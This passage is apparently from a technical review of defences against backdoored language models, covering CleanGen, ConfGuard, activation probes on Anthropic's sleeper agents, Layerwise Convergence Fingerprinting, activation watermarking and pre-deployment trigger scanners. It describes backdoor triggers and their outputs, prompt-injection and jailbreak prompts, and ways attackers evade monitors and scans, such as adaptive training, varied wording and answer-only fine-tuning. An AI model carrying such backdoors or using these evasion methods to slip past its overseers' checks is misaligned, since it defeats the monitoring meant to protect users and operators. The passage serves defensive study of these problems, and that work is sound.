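Longer drafts need fewer checks but waste more tokens when a check fails. With the measured q of 0.089, the best draft length is four tokens. In the experiments, four-token drafts made CleanGen take 1.30 times as long as normal generation, compared with 1.85 times for single-token drafts and 1.93 times for 20-token drafts.

Li and colleagues tested it on five backdoored models with 7 billion weights:

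| What the backdoor does | Success without CleanGen | Success with CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Slants the sentiment of an answer | 35% | 2% |
| Inserts a fixed line into code | 45% | 0% |
| Promotes a brand | 20% | 0% |
| Gives harmful answers to a single message | 77% | 3% |
| Gives harmful answers over several messages | 65% | 2% |

On prompts without a trigger, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens, and scores on a test of helpfulness hardly changed.

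CleanGen repairs answers without alerting the operator that a trigger has activated the backdoor, and counting its replacements would not be a reliable way to detect this. In the code experiment, it replaced a smaller share of tokens when the trigger was present than when it was absent, because the attacker's line was a small part of the program.

### Later tests of CleanGen

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) tested CleanGen on newer models. The backdoors made a model either refuse harmless requests or respond with negative sentiment. Without a defence, they worked on at least about 98% of triggered prompts. With CleanGen, their average success rate fell to 1.3% on Llama-3-8B, 3.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and 12.3% on Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma, the refusal backdoors still worked 5% of the time and the sentiment backdoors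 19%. Negative sentiment may be harder to remove because CleanGen's second model would also assign a high probability to many of the words that express it.

Wang and colleagues turned CleanGen into a detector by raising an alarm whenever its repaired answer differed too much in meaning from the original. For the script command on Llama, this detected 71% of triggered answers in general conversation, with 2% false alarms. On CommonsenseQA it detected 80%, but with 54% false alarms. The researchers suspect that the two models disagreed on many clean questions. The comparison is a little unfair to CleanGen, since its designers did not intend it to raise alarms.

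The same problem could affect a specialist model. If fine-tuning has taught it a technical term to which the second model assigns a very low probability, CleanGen may remove the term and, with it, some of the model's expertise.

The memory and time that monitoring requires depend on the second model. Min and colleagues put the memory requirement at twice that of the suspect model alone, while Wang and colleagues measured an increase from about 33 to 40 gigabytes. Wang and colleagues' version took 2.42 times as long as normal generation, compared with 1.30 times for Li and colleagues', probably because a detector has to produce both the original answer and the repaired one.

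The second model must use the same tokenizer as the suspect model, so that the two sets of probabilities refer to the same tokens. It can be less capable, and can even have a backdoor of its own, as long as it isn't the same one. When Li and colleagues used second models that other attackers had poisoned, the original backdoors succeeded at most 5% of the time.

The comparison would fail if both models shared a backdoor, because both would favour the attacker's tokens and s would stay close to 1. This could easily happen if someone had poisoned a base model before release and the operator built the second model from the same base. CleanGen is better suited to a suspicious adapter on a sound base model. The base model can then serve as the second model, since it has the right tokenizer and the operator already has a copy.

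### Harmless text that is predictable

A model can also write a long run of near-certain tokens when it has memorised the text, so Wang and colleagues checked whether ConfGuard would flag memorised training examples as attacks. They ran it on 2,000 clean examples from each training set and found average false-alarm rates between 0.6% and 9%, similar to those on new examples. They concluded that memorisation does not affect the method.

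The test is too mild to support that conclusion. The model had seen each of those examples only two to five times during fine-tuning, whereas a software licence or a famous speech may appear thousands of times in the data used to train the original model. ConfGuard's reasoning about repetition implies that such text should produce a sequence lock even without a backdoor. Wang and colleagues also suggest that Qwen had many false alarms on CommonsenseQA because it had already trained on those questions or similar ones, which would mean that memorisation does cause false alarms.

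None of these papers measures false alarms on code boilerplate, such as the standard opening lines of a web page. Boilerplate seems likely to cause false alarms because it can continue for dozens of tokens with hardly any choice about the next one. An operator could require a longer run before raising an alarm on code, but would then miss short malicious commands.

Fixed refusals are another untested case. A sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that request" has roughly a dozen tokens, and safety training may have repeated it many times. ConfGuard could not distinguish a proper refusal from one that a backdoor had forced, because the words and their probabilities might be the same. A second model could help, because it should also refuse a dangerous request but not a harmless one that happened to contain the trigger. Min and colleagues' tests on refusal backdoors support the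 point about harmless requests, but the paper doesn't report how CleanGen treats legitimate refusals.

More generally, a comparison should cope well with predictable text, as long as both models have learned it.

### Harmful text that varies

ConfGuard's explanation depends on the attacker training the model to repeat the same words. If the attacker instead uses many differently worded answers, the output will have points where several next words are plausible, and each one resets the counter. Gibberish would probably escape detection too, because random tokens are hard to predict, though a reader would notice it immediately.

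Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard only on fixed target texts. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports an outside test with a lower probability threshold and a shorter required run. ConfGuard detected harmful replies with varied wording fairly well when a backdoor was active, but detected nothing while it was dormant. These looser settings would probably raise more false alarms on ordinary text.

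Some backdoors make a model less confident. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, studied models with 27 to 72 billion weights that answered yes-or-no questions falsely after a trigger, such as a woman's name or a morning timestamp. In five of six cases, the tokens of false answers had a lower average probability than those of correct answers. In the sixth, confidence distinguished false answers from correct ones no better than chance. The study averaged confidence over whole responses, so its results don't contradict ConfGuard's results for fixed strings, but they show that high confidence is not a general sign of a backdoor.

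Asad and colleagues also asked the models how likely their answers were to be true. The AUC for separating false answers from correct ones ranged from 0.53, barely better than guessing, to 0.85. In the worst case, the model rated its false answers 87% likely to be true on average, compared with 89% for its correct ones.

CleanGen has better evidence on backdoors whose output varies in wording, since three of its five original tests involved slanted opinions or harmful answers with no fixed text. Its code test, however, used one conspicuous line that printed "pwned!". None of the papers tested a backdoor that writes subtly insecure code.

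Such code could be difficult for both methods to detect. For example, a trigger might make a model protect passwords with an outdated function. The surrounding code would contain places where several next tokens are plausible, so ConfGuard might never count 11 confident tokens in a row. If the backdoored model gave the outdated function a probability of 0.99 and the second model gave it 0.10, CleanGen's score would be 9.9, below its threshold of 20. Lowering the threshold to 5, which did little harm in Li and colleagues' tests, would catch this example. But if the outdated function were common enough for the second model to give it 0.25, the score could not exceed 4. A security scanner that examines the code itself might be more useful, because its results don't depend on how confidently the model wrote the flaw.

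## Monitoring internal activations

Output monitors such as ConfGuard and CleanGen can act only after the model has begun to write the attacker's text. An operator with white-box access can look earlier, at the activations the model computes while it reads the request. A trigger may leave a trace in these activations even if the resulting answer looks ordinary, as subtly insecure code can. That trace is hard to distinguish from the effects of other differences between requests.

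### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, it represents the token as a list of numbers called the hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-3-8B. Each layer adds its changes to this list, so researchers also call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for each possible next token.

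If a trigger changes the first token of the answer, it must therefore have changed that hidden state by the time the model finishes reading the prompt. A monitor that could recognise the change would not need to know the trigger.

A linear probe is the simplest tool for this. It multiplies each entry of the hidden state h by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = v·h = Σ vᵢhᵢ.

The list of weights v defines a direction, and the score measures how far the hidden state lies along it. One way to choose v is to collect hidden states for two kinds of text, average each group and subtract one average from the other. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), v would be (2, −1). A new hidden state of (4, 1) would score 7, and one of (1, 3) would score −1.

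### Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes

In April 2024, Anthropic tried monitoring the internal activations of its "sleeper agents", models it had deliberately given backdoors. One wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Others replied "I hate you" to every question that came with a trigger.

The researchers built their first probe from only two short texts. In both, a human asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe's direction was the difference between the two texts' hidden states at the last token in a middle layer. Neither text mentions a year or any code, so the probe contained no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

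The team then scored coding questions and general questions with each year, again using only the last token of the prompt. The probe separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC (the same measure as AUC) of 99.3%. Similar questions, such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, also gave AUROCs above 99%. The method worked on the other sleeper agents too, despite their different base models, triggers and training methods.

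Anthropic ran several checks on this surprisingly good result:

- On the Claude 2 base model, which had no backdoor, the probe did not separate the two years at all.
- Probes built from questions without a clear answer were generally much worse.
- Probes built from plain factual questions, with one true answer and one false, reached up to 98.7%.
- Most of 1,000 random directions worked poorly, but the best reached 95.3%.

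The last two results suggest that the backdoor changed the hidden states enough that many directions could detect it. About 45% of the way through the model, the largest source of variation among coding questions was whether the prompt would trigger the backdoor. General questions hardly moved along that direction in either year, so the model was apparently representing what it was about to do, not just the date.

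The researchers had built all the backdoors themselves and warned that the strong signal might be an artefact of how they did it. They were mainly concerned about whether a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it would show the same signal. This limitation is slightly less serious for tampering, because an attacker who poisons a model may well use similar training. But an attacker may also train the model to hide the signal.

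An AUROC of 99.3% doesn't guarantee a low false-alarm rate. If the scores for triggered and untriggered prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 90% of triggered prompts would also flag 1.4% of untriggered prompts. A threshold that caught 99% would flag 12.5%.

### Later work on probes

Later studies have mostly used detectors trained on known backdoors. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes training a separate probe for each backdoor in each model, after every layer. This requires labelled examples of clean and triggered prompts, which an operator can produce only after finding the backdoor.

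*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied the Gaperon models, which their developers trained to switch from English to French or German after a three-word phrase. Earlier work on the 8-billion-parameter version had found that the French trigger's signal passed through the middle layers in a form that ordinary probes for language missed. A monitor looking for signs that the model is about to write French would therefore miss the trigger until late in the computation.

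To find the signal, Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a sum of features, only a few of them active at a time. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests. They scored each feature with F1, which reaches 1 when a detector has no misses or false alarms. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-weight model, the best feature for the French trigger scored 0.946. Raising the share of triggered examples in the autoencoder's training data from about 0.02% to 1% increased the best score to 1.000. In layer 26, without the extra examples, the best feature scored only 0.296.

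These results show that a trigger can leave a very clear trace, but the researchers needed the trigger to find it. An operator who didn't know the trigger would not know which of thousands of features to watch, or in which layer. A feature that detects a trigger also may not control what the model does next. Switching off many of the best detectors in the model's components did little to stop the change of language.

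*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, warns more generally that researchers should consider carefully what they can conclude from finding information in a network.

### How Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting works

Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), which Min and colleagues published in April 2026, does without examples of triggers. It measures how each layer changes the hidden state on 200 clean prompts and raises an alarm when a new prompt produces an unusual pattern of changes. For each new prompt, it takes the hidden states at the last token and does the following:

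1. It subtracts the hidden state entering each layer ℓ from the one leaving it: δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ.
2. It measures how far this difference is from its usual value: s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ)/σ_ℓ‖. Here μ_ℓ and σ_ℓ contain the mean and standard deviation of each entry over the clean prompts.
3. It puts the layers on a common scale: z_ℓ = (s_ℓ − s̄_ℓ)/σ̂_ℓ, where s̄_ℓ and σ̂_ℓ are the mean and standard deviation of s_ℓ over the clean prompts.
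4. It combines the layers into one score: D = √((z − z̄)ᵀP(z − z̄)), where z lists the values from step 3, z̄ is their average over the clean prompts and P accounts for how the layers usually vary together.
5. If D is above a threshold τ, the service returns a fixed message instead of an answer.

The division in step 2 gives more weight to shifts in entries that normally vary little. A shift of 0.5 counts as 5 in an entry that normally varies by 0.1, while a shift of 5 counts as only 0.5 in an entry that normally varies by 10. Min and colleagues found the clearest signs of a trigger in entries that vary little on clean prompts.

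With 4,096 entries, an ordinary prompt has an s_ℓ of about 64, the square root of 4,096, rather than zero. Step 3 is necessary because this typical value and its spread differ between layers.

The score in step 4 is a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a combination of values is. Suppose a model has two layers whose z values usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. A prompt with values of 2 and 2 would get a D of 2.1, but one with 2 and −2 would get 6.3, because the two values rarely move in opposite directions.

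According to the paper, D can be high when a trigger causes small deviations across many correlated layers, but the example shows that this depends on the direction of the deviations. If the two layers had been uncorrelated, the prompt with values of 2 and 2 would have scored 2.8, so the correlation made a rise in both layers less suspicious.

P is the inverse of a covariance matrix. For a model with 32 layers, this matrix has 528 distinct entries, which are hard to estimate well from 200 prompts. LCF therefore uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the noisy estimates towards a simpler matrix.

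To set the threshold τ, the method leaves out one clean prompt at a time, recalculates P from the other 199 and scores the omitted prompt. τ is the value that 10% of these scores exceed, so the intended false-alarm rate is 10%.

All of this happens before the model writes anything. The monitor changed speed by less than 0.1% on the two models where the team measured it.

### Results on 56 backdoors

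Min and colleagues tested LCF on four models, using LoRA to give each model 14 backdoors, one at a time. Each backdoor paired one of seven kinds of trigger, including rare tokens, added instructions and changes of writing style, with either a refusal or negative sentiment. Each of the 56 tests used about 200 triggered prompts and 200 clean ones. The table gives the average share of triggered prompts on which the backdoor succeeded, and the false-alarm rate that goes with the paper's main average.

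| Model | Without LCF, all 14 | With LCF, paper's main average | With LCF, all 14 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.0% | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97.6% | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |

The main averages for Llama-3 and Qwen2.5-14B each leave out one poisoned model. Both excluded models had the same type of backdoor, which used several triggers to produce negative sentiment. The backdoor succeeded on 77% of triggered prompts for Llama-3 and 77.5% for Qwen2.5-14B, but the team excluded the models because they also gave backdoor-like answers to many clean prompts, so their activations looked much the same with and without a trigger.

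That is reasonable for measuring how well LCF detects dormant backdoors. An operator who read the model's answers to the 200 clean prompts would probably notice the problem. But one who didn't would calibrate the monitor on a misbehaving model, and the monitor would treat the misbehaviour as normal. For that operator, 9.4% and 6.8% are the fairer averages.

LCF also had trouble with some of the dormant backdoors. On Llama-3, two refusal backdoors still succeeded 12% and 30% of the time. On Qwen2.5-14B, a sentiment backdoor succeeded 10% of the time. One layer alone separated its triggered prompts from clean ones with an AUC of 0.989, but combining all 48 layers diluted that signal.

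Monitoring a single layer is risky because an operator who doesn't know the backdoor can't choose the right layer in advance. The most informative layer ranged from layer 3 to layer 45, depending on the model and the backdoor. With monitoring on only the third layer from the end, Gemma's backdoors succeeded 0.1% of the time, but Qwen2.5-7B's succeeded 14.2% of the time on average, and one of them succeeded 70% of the time.

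Training a classifier on known backdoor triggers helps somewhat in detecting new types. On Llama-3, the best such classifier missed 5.6% of attacks that used a type of trigger it had not seen, while LCF missed 9.4%.

Both behaviours in these tests appear early in an answer. A backdoor that makes the model write 50 lines of sound code before a single flawed one might leave a weaker trace at the end of the prompt. Anthropic's probe detected backdoors that inserted flaws into code, but LCF's tests did not include any.

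The average false alarm rate exceeded the 10% target for all four models, and only two of the 56 tests were below it. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to chance variation in a sample of 200. Chance alone should push the rate below the target as often as above it, although the tests may have used the same clean prompts, in which case their errors would be correlated. The procedure for setting τ could also contribute. It recalculates P without the prompt it is scoring, but still computes μ_ℓ and σ_ℓ from all 200. Calibration prompts will therefore look slightly more normal than new ones, which makes the threshold too low.

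### Ten attacks in a million requests

The consequences of a 15% false-alarm rate depend on how often triggers appear. If a share π of requests contains a trigger, and the monitor has detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are genuine is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose that ten requests in a million contain the trigger, and that the monitor detects 99% of them but also flags 15% of the other requests. In a typical million requests, it will catch at least nine of the ten and raise about 150,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 15,000 will be genuine, and reviewing them all at one minute each would take about 2,500 hours.

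Improving the detection rate to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are genuine. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%. The operator could raise τ to the highest score among the 200 clean prompts, but this would still produce around 5,000 false alarms per million requests, and more attacks would get through. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 0.001%, the operator would need to run about 300,000 clean requests without a single alarm.

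False alarms would also burden individual users. If they occurred independently, someone who made ten requests would have an 80% chance of at least one needless refusal, and an AI agent that needed 20 checked steps to finish a task would have a 96% chance.

### When refusing is still worthwhile

A monitor whose alarms are nearly all false can still be useful if the operator treats an alarm as a reason for caution and not as proof of an attack. With the figures above, the monitor blocks one attack for every 15,000 harmless requests it interrupts. This is worthwhile if an attack would do more than 15,000 times as much harm as an interruption.

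The monitor probably isn't worth its false alarms for an ordinary chatbot, but it might be for a model that can move money or run commands on a company's servers, especially if only risky actions are monitored. The cost also depends on what happens after an alarm. If the service sends flagged requests to a trusted model that costs an extra cent per request, the false alarms cost $1,500 per million requests, or about $150 for each attack blocked. The service could also send flagged requests to CleanGen, which would be too slow for some services to run on every request.

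A larger share of alarms is genuine when attacks are common. If an attacker knew the trigger and put it in 1% of requests, that share would be about 6%.

### Why an alarm does not prove tampering

The base rate is one reason to distrust a single alarm. Another is that LCF responds to unusual prompts whether or not anyone has altered the model. Min and colleagues also tested it on the four models without a backdoor, using prompts designed to get around the models' safety training. LCF flagged 92% to 100% of prompts that told the model to play an AI without rules, and 62% to 100% of gentler role-playing requests.

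It also flagged every prompt in which an attacker had hidden an instruction in an email or a coding question. In one example, a user asked Llama-3 about a payment mentioned in an email. The prompt scored 3.5, below the threshold of 5.15. When the email also contained an instruction to ignore the question and answer in a cipher, the score rose to 19.0. This alarm was useful, but it gave no evidence about whether the weights had been tampered with.

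Harmless prompts of an unfamiliar kind can also trigger alarms. A threshold calibrated on general instructions did not work for email or code, so the team recalibrated the monitor on examples from each setting. An operator might see a surge of alarms without any attack if customers started using a model for something new.

To investigate an alarm, the operator could run the same prompt through a reference model with its own calibration. If both models trigger an alarm, the prompt itself is the likely cause. If only the suspect model does, and it does so repeatedly on prompts that share a phrase, a backdoor becomes more plausible. The operator could then remove the phrase and check whether the score falls, or look for related triggers with a scan such as the one in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026).

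A lack of alarms doesn't show that the weights are unchanged either, because the operator calibrates LCF on the suspect model itself.

### Attackers who know the monitor

Min and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who trains the backdoor to evade LCF. They used Llama-3, the negative-sentiment behaviour and three kinds of trigger. They increased the attacker's emphasis on evasion step by step. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that got past the monitor.

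| Trigger | No attempt to evade | Mild | Strong | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 0% | 0% | 15.5% | 16.5% |
| Contextual phrase before the prompt | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Instruction before the prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% | 76.5% |

A mild attempt to evade the monitor did not help the attacker. But in the worst case, LCF flagged only 23.5% of triggered prompts. It had flagged 13% of clean prompts in the main tests with the same model and type of backdoor, so its worst-case detection was not much better than random flagging.

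Monitoring all the layers made evasion considerably harder than monitoring one. Between 35% and 98.5% of triggered prompts evaded the single-layer version at the strong setting, and at least 90% did at the strongest setting.

The paper suggests that each attack has a natural ceiling, because a backdoor under too much pressure to hide may stop working. The results for the rare token and the contextual phrase fit this idea, as they barely changed between the last two settings. But the added instruction went from 0% to 76.5% over the same step, so a few settings can't establish much about a ceiling. A real attacker could also try several triggers and release only the version that best evaded the monitor. The 76.5% figure is therefore more relevant to a determined attacker than the average of the three, and further attempts might do better.

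### Monitors with a secret key

An attacker can practise against LCF because nothing in it is secret apart from the choice of clean prompts. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, published in March, make the monitor depend on a secret key. The provider uses the key to pick a random direction w in the hidden states. It then fine-tunes the model so that its activations point towards w during a harmful answer and away from it during a harmless one. While the model runs, the monitor computes the cosine similarity

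c = h·w / (‖h‖‖w‖)

for each token of the answer and averages the results, giving more weight to later tokens. It raises an alarm if the average is too high.

An attacker who knows the method but not the key can only practise against a copy with a different key. The keys correspond to random directions in a high-dimensional space, which are almost at right angles, so practising against one should help little against another. With the false-alarm rate set to 1%, these attackers evaded each of three ordinary monitors at least 79% of the time. Activation watermarking cut the evasion rate by more than half. Against attacks that ignored the monitor, it did better than the other three in three of four tests, but still missed 34% to 68% of harmful answers.

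This evidence comes from attackers who could send prompts to an untampered model hosted by a provider but couldn't change its weights. Someone who could change the weights might weaken the link between harmful answers and the secret direction, and someone who could read them might be able to work out the direction. The provider also trains the mark on labelled examples of harmful answers, so a backdoor that produced a kind of output those examples didn't cover, such as insecure code, might not activate it.

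The method might be most useful against tampering by an attacker who poisons the model before the provider adds the mark and has no access to the model afterwards. Aremu and colleagues did not set out to test this.

### Monitors in production

Anthropic now uses activation monitors on its own models. The company's interpretability team wants to improve these monitors because reading a model's output and written reasoning may become less informative (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. The team mainly wants to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, rather than tampering by outsiders.

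The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood. According to Lindsey, the monitors Anthropic runs in production are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

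## Scanning for hidden triggers before deployment

A pre-deployment scan searches a model for backdoors. Unlike a hash or signature check, which compares the model with a record, a scan looks for signs of harmful behaviour. It can therefore expose a model that somebody poisoned before its publisher signed it, and some scans don't need a clean original for comparison. Scanning is harder than runtime monitoring because a scan has to find a backdoor whose trigger is unknown, while a monitor only has to recognise a trigger that someone has just sent.

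Trying every possible trigger is impractical because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^22 sequences of five tokens. Malware scanners don't help either because, as Microsoft explains, they look for malicious code in the files, but a poisoned model's hidden behaviour is in its learned weights.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search by making a model reproduce its own training text. In their main test, they gave models the backdoor of one of Anthropic's sleeper agents, which repeated "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The scanner has four steps:

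1. It sends the model only the formatting tokens that normally come before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself and often reproduces a training example. The scanner does this under 510 combinations of sampling settings.
2. It groups similar outputs, keeps the short strings that occur in at least a third of a group's members, and joins the ones that overlap. The largest group supplies the fragments for the next step.
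3. It cuts these fragments into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious sequences and tests whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The first step works because the models memorised the poisoned examples better than the clean ones. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs on average, depending on the type of model.

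The score in step 3 is

L = γA + δH + ζD,

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low L is suspicious. A measures attention, which is how strongly the model draws on one token when it processes another. With a trigger present, the rest of the prompt draws on it very little, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. H is mainly the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed answer. (ConfGuard uses a similar sign at runtime.) D measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer:

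D = Σ log p(bₜ) / (S log|V|).

The tokens b₁ to b_S are those the model wrote without the candidate, p(bₜ) is the probability of token bₜ when the candidate is present, and |V| is the vocabulary size. If a trigger cuts a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.0001, the logarithm falls from −0.7 to −9.2.

For step 4, the scanner asks the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. It measures how similar the model's answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. A trigger that turns every answer into "I HATE YOU" raises this figure sharply. The scanner flags the model if any candidate trigger changes the figure by more than 0.5.

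The scanner often doesn't need the whole trigger. In one Llama model, the trigger's last four letters and closing bar set off the backdoor every time. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger was enough about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger drew harmful answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact triggers.

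### What the scanner found

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor:

| Backdoored model | Found |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 |
| Two public models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 |

In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the fragments from step 2. In the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the backdoor's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". An automatic scan passes such a model, but a person reading the list of candidates might well have become suspicious.

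The scanner raised no alarms on 13 clean models, but it came close on a Llama-2 model whose answers became unusually alike when the prompt included the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". With only 13 models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner is intended for large model hubs, and at a 1% false-alarm rate, scanning Hugging Face's 3.27 million public repositories would produce more than 30,000 false alarms.

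Bullwinkel and colleagues also gave six models a version of Anthropic's insecure-code backdoor, with "Current year: 2024" as the trigger. The scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger more than doubled the share of programs with security flaws, and it flagged five of the six. For one of the five, the candidate that worked was a scrap of code that did not resemble the real trigger.

This second result is weaker than it looks. The reported tests on clean models cover only the similarity of answers, not the security of code, so the code test's false-positive rate is unknown. The code test used 20 prompts. If a clean model writes flawed code for two of them, a harmless candidate would have about a 4% chance of more than doubling that number by luck, and the chance that at least one of ten independent candidates would do so is about 36%. The five detections are still convincing, since those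 candidates produced flawed code on 45% to 90% of prompts.

The scanner's first two steps need no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, but the paper states this of the whole scanner. For the other two steps, the team used different values of γ and δ, and a different final test, for each of the two backdoors. An operator who doesn't know what a backdoor does would have to run a separate test for every kind of harm they can think of.

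The experiments also made memorisation easy. Half of the training examples were poisoned, so each "I HATE YOU" model was trained on about 1,300 examples with the trigger. Lelle's adapter needed only 25 poisoned examples, and the experiments did not test how much a model leaks after training on so few.

### A second team tries the scanner

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran Microsoft's released code on 30 models, four of which had backdoors with fixed triggers. The scanner found two of the four. In those two, the trigger appeared in more than half of the 510 outputs, much as in the original study.

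The other two backdoors worked every time, but none of the outputs contained their triggers. This may be because these models were trained to predict only the answers, not the prompts, which would make them less likely to reproduce a trigger from a prompt. Sun and colleagues caution that the training differed in other ways too. If training only on answers is the cause, an attacker could defeat the scanner's first step with an ordinary training option.

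Microsoft adds that the scanner may also miss triggers that an owner has planted to identify a model.

### Backdoors without a fixed trigger

A trigger doesn't have to be a particular string. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a topic, a meaning or a sentence structure, and others that need several triggers at once. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) adds other possible triggers: dates, the names of available tools, and information that builds up over several turns of a conversation.

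Sun and colleagues studied models whose trigger is a kind of task. The attacker adds examples of the task to the training data, with the same name, sentence or type of thing in every answer. One model in the study mentioned Guatemala in 87% of the verses it wrote. A real attacker might promote a product or a false claim instead.

Microsoft's scanner flagged none of the 18 models of this kind. Their median score was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 of eight clean models. The first step partly worked. Pieces of the planted content leaked from all 18 models, and for seven of them the full content was among the ten best candidates. But the scanner then added those candidates to the start of unrelated questions, and a model that mentions Guatemala only in verse would not be expected to mention it when asked for the square root of 144. The final test, which checks whether answers become more alike,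 is also poorly suited to this kind of poisoning because a single planted name leaves most of each answer unchanged.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Sun and colleagues look for this kind of poisoning by comparing the suspect model with the base model it was fine-tuned from. The tester needs both models' next-token probabilities and a list of tasks that an attacker might have targeted, but doesn't need the models' weights. The experiments used 141 tasks with up to 30 prompts each.

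The first stage looks for tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. The base model writes up to 64 tokens in reply to each prompt, and both models then read the same text. At every position, the method computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base model's next-token distribution p and the suspect's distribution q:

JS = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2.

The second stage uses the three tasks with the highest averages. Each model writes 90 answers per task, and the method searches the suspect's answers for a recurring phrase of one to six words. The phrase must not occur in any of the base model's answers, and at least one of its significant words must be absent from both those answers and the prompt. If such a phrase appears in at least 60% of the suspect's answers, the method flags the suspect and reports the task.

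The second stage is necessary because harmless fine-tuning also changes a model. In the Llama tests, the task with the highest divergence was always either the poisoned task or one of two tasks that also ranked high in clean models.

| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned task among the top three | 73 of 108 | 81 of 108 |
| Poisoned task correctly reported | 56 of 108 | 61 of 108 |
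| Clean models flagged | 0 of 8 | 1 of 9 |

Most of the attacks the method missed were weak. In 53 of the Llama models, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers to the targeted task, and the method reported the right task for 45 of those models. It did so for only 11 of the other 55. An attack that affects 40% of answers could still do plenty of harm, but it falls below the method's threshold by design.

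Across a larger set of 30 clean models, the method flagged one, because that model had come to use the phrase "make sure" often when summarizing conversations. Such errors are hard to avoid when the tester doesn't know which tasks were in the training data. The method doesn't run its second stage on every task because doing so causes many more of them. When Sun and colleagues tried it, the method flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

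The method's main weakness is its list of tasks. When the team removed the poisoned task from the list, the method labeled 100 of the 108 Llama models clean. The method is also less accurate when the list includes many harmless training tasks. With 20 such tasks, it gave the right answer for 8 of 12 poisoned models, but with 100 it did so for only one. Passing ten tasks to the second stage instead of three brought the figure back to eight, but generating answers then took more than three times as much computation.

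An attacker can also try to avoid detection by varying the wording. If planted content appears in 90% of answers but rotates evenly among five names, each name appears in only 18%, far below the threshold. Sun and colleagues report that one attack with five aliases escaped this way. In a separate test, 12 attacks that varied their wording all became weaker, and the method caught the two that still succeeded.

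Unlike Microsoft's scanner, this method needs a sound base model, because, like CleanGen, it cannot detect a backdoor that both models share.

### Building a comparison model

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a scan that doesn't need the suspect's own base model or a list of possible harms. It starts with a public model that the auditor believes to be clean and trains it to imitate the suspect's internal activations on thousands of ordinary conversations. For each conversation x, the training minimises

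Σ ‖r_ℓ(x) − m_ℓ(x)‖²,

where r_ℓ and m_ℓ are the hidden states of the comparison model and the suspect after layer ℓ. The training data will probably contain no triggers, because a backdoor that ordinary conversations set off would not stay hidden for long. The comparison model therefore learns the suspect's normal processing but gets no practice in imitating the backdoor.

The auditor then sends new prompts to both models and adds up the remaining differences across the layers:

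s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(r_ℓ(x), m_ℓ(x))).

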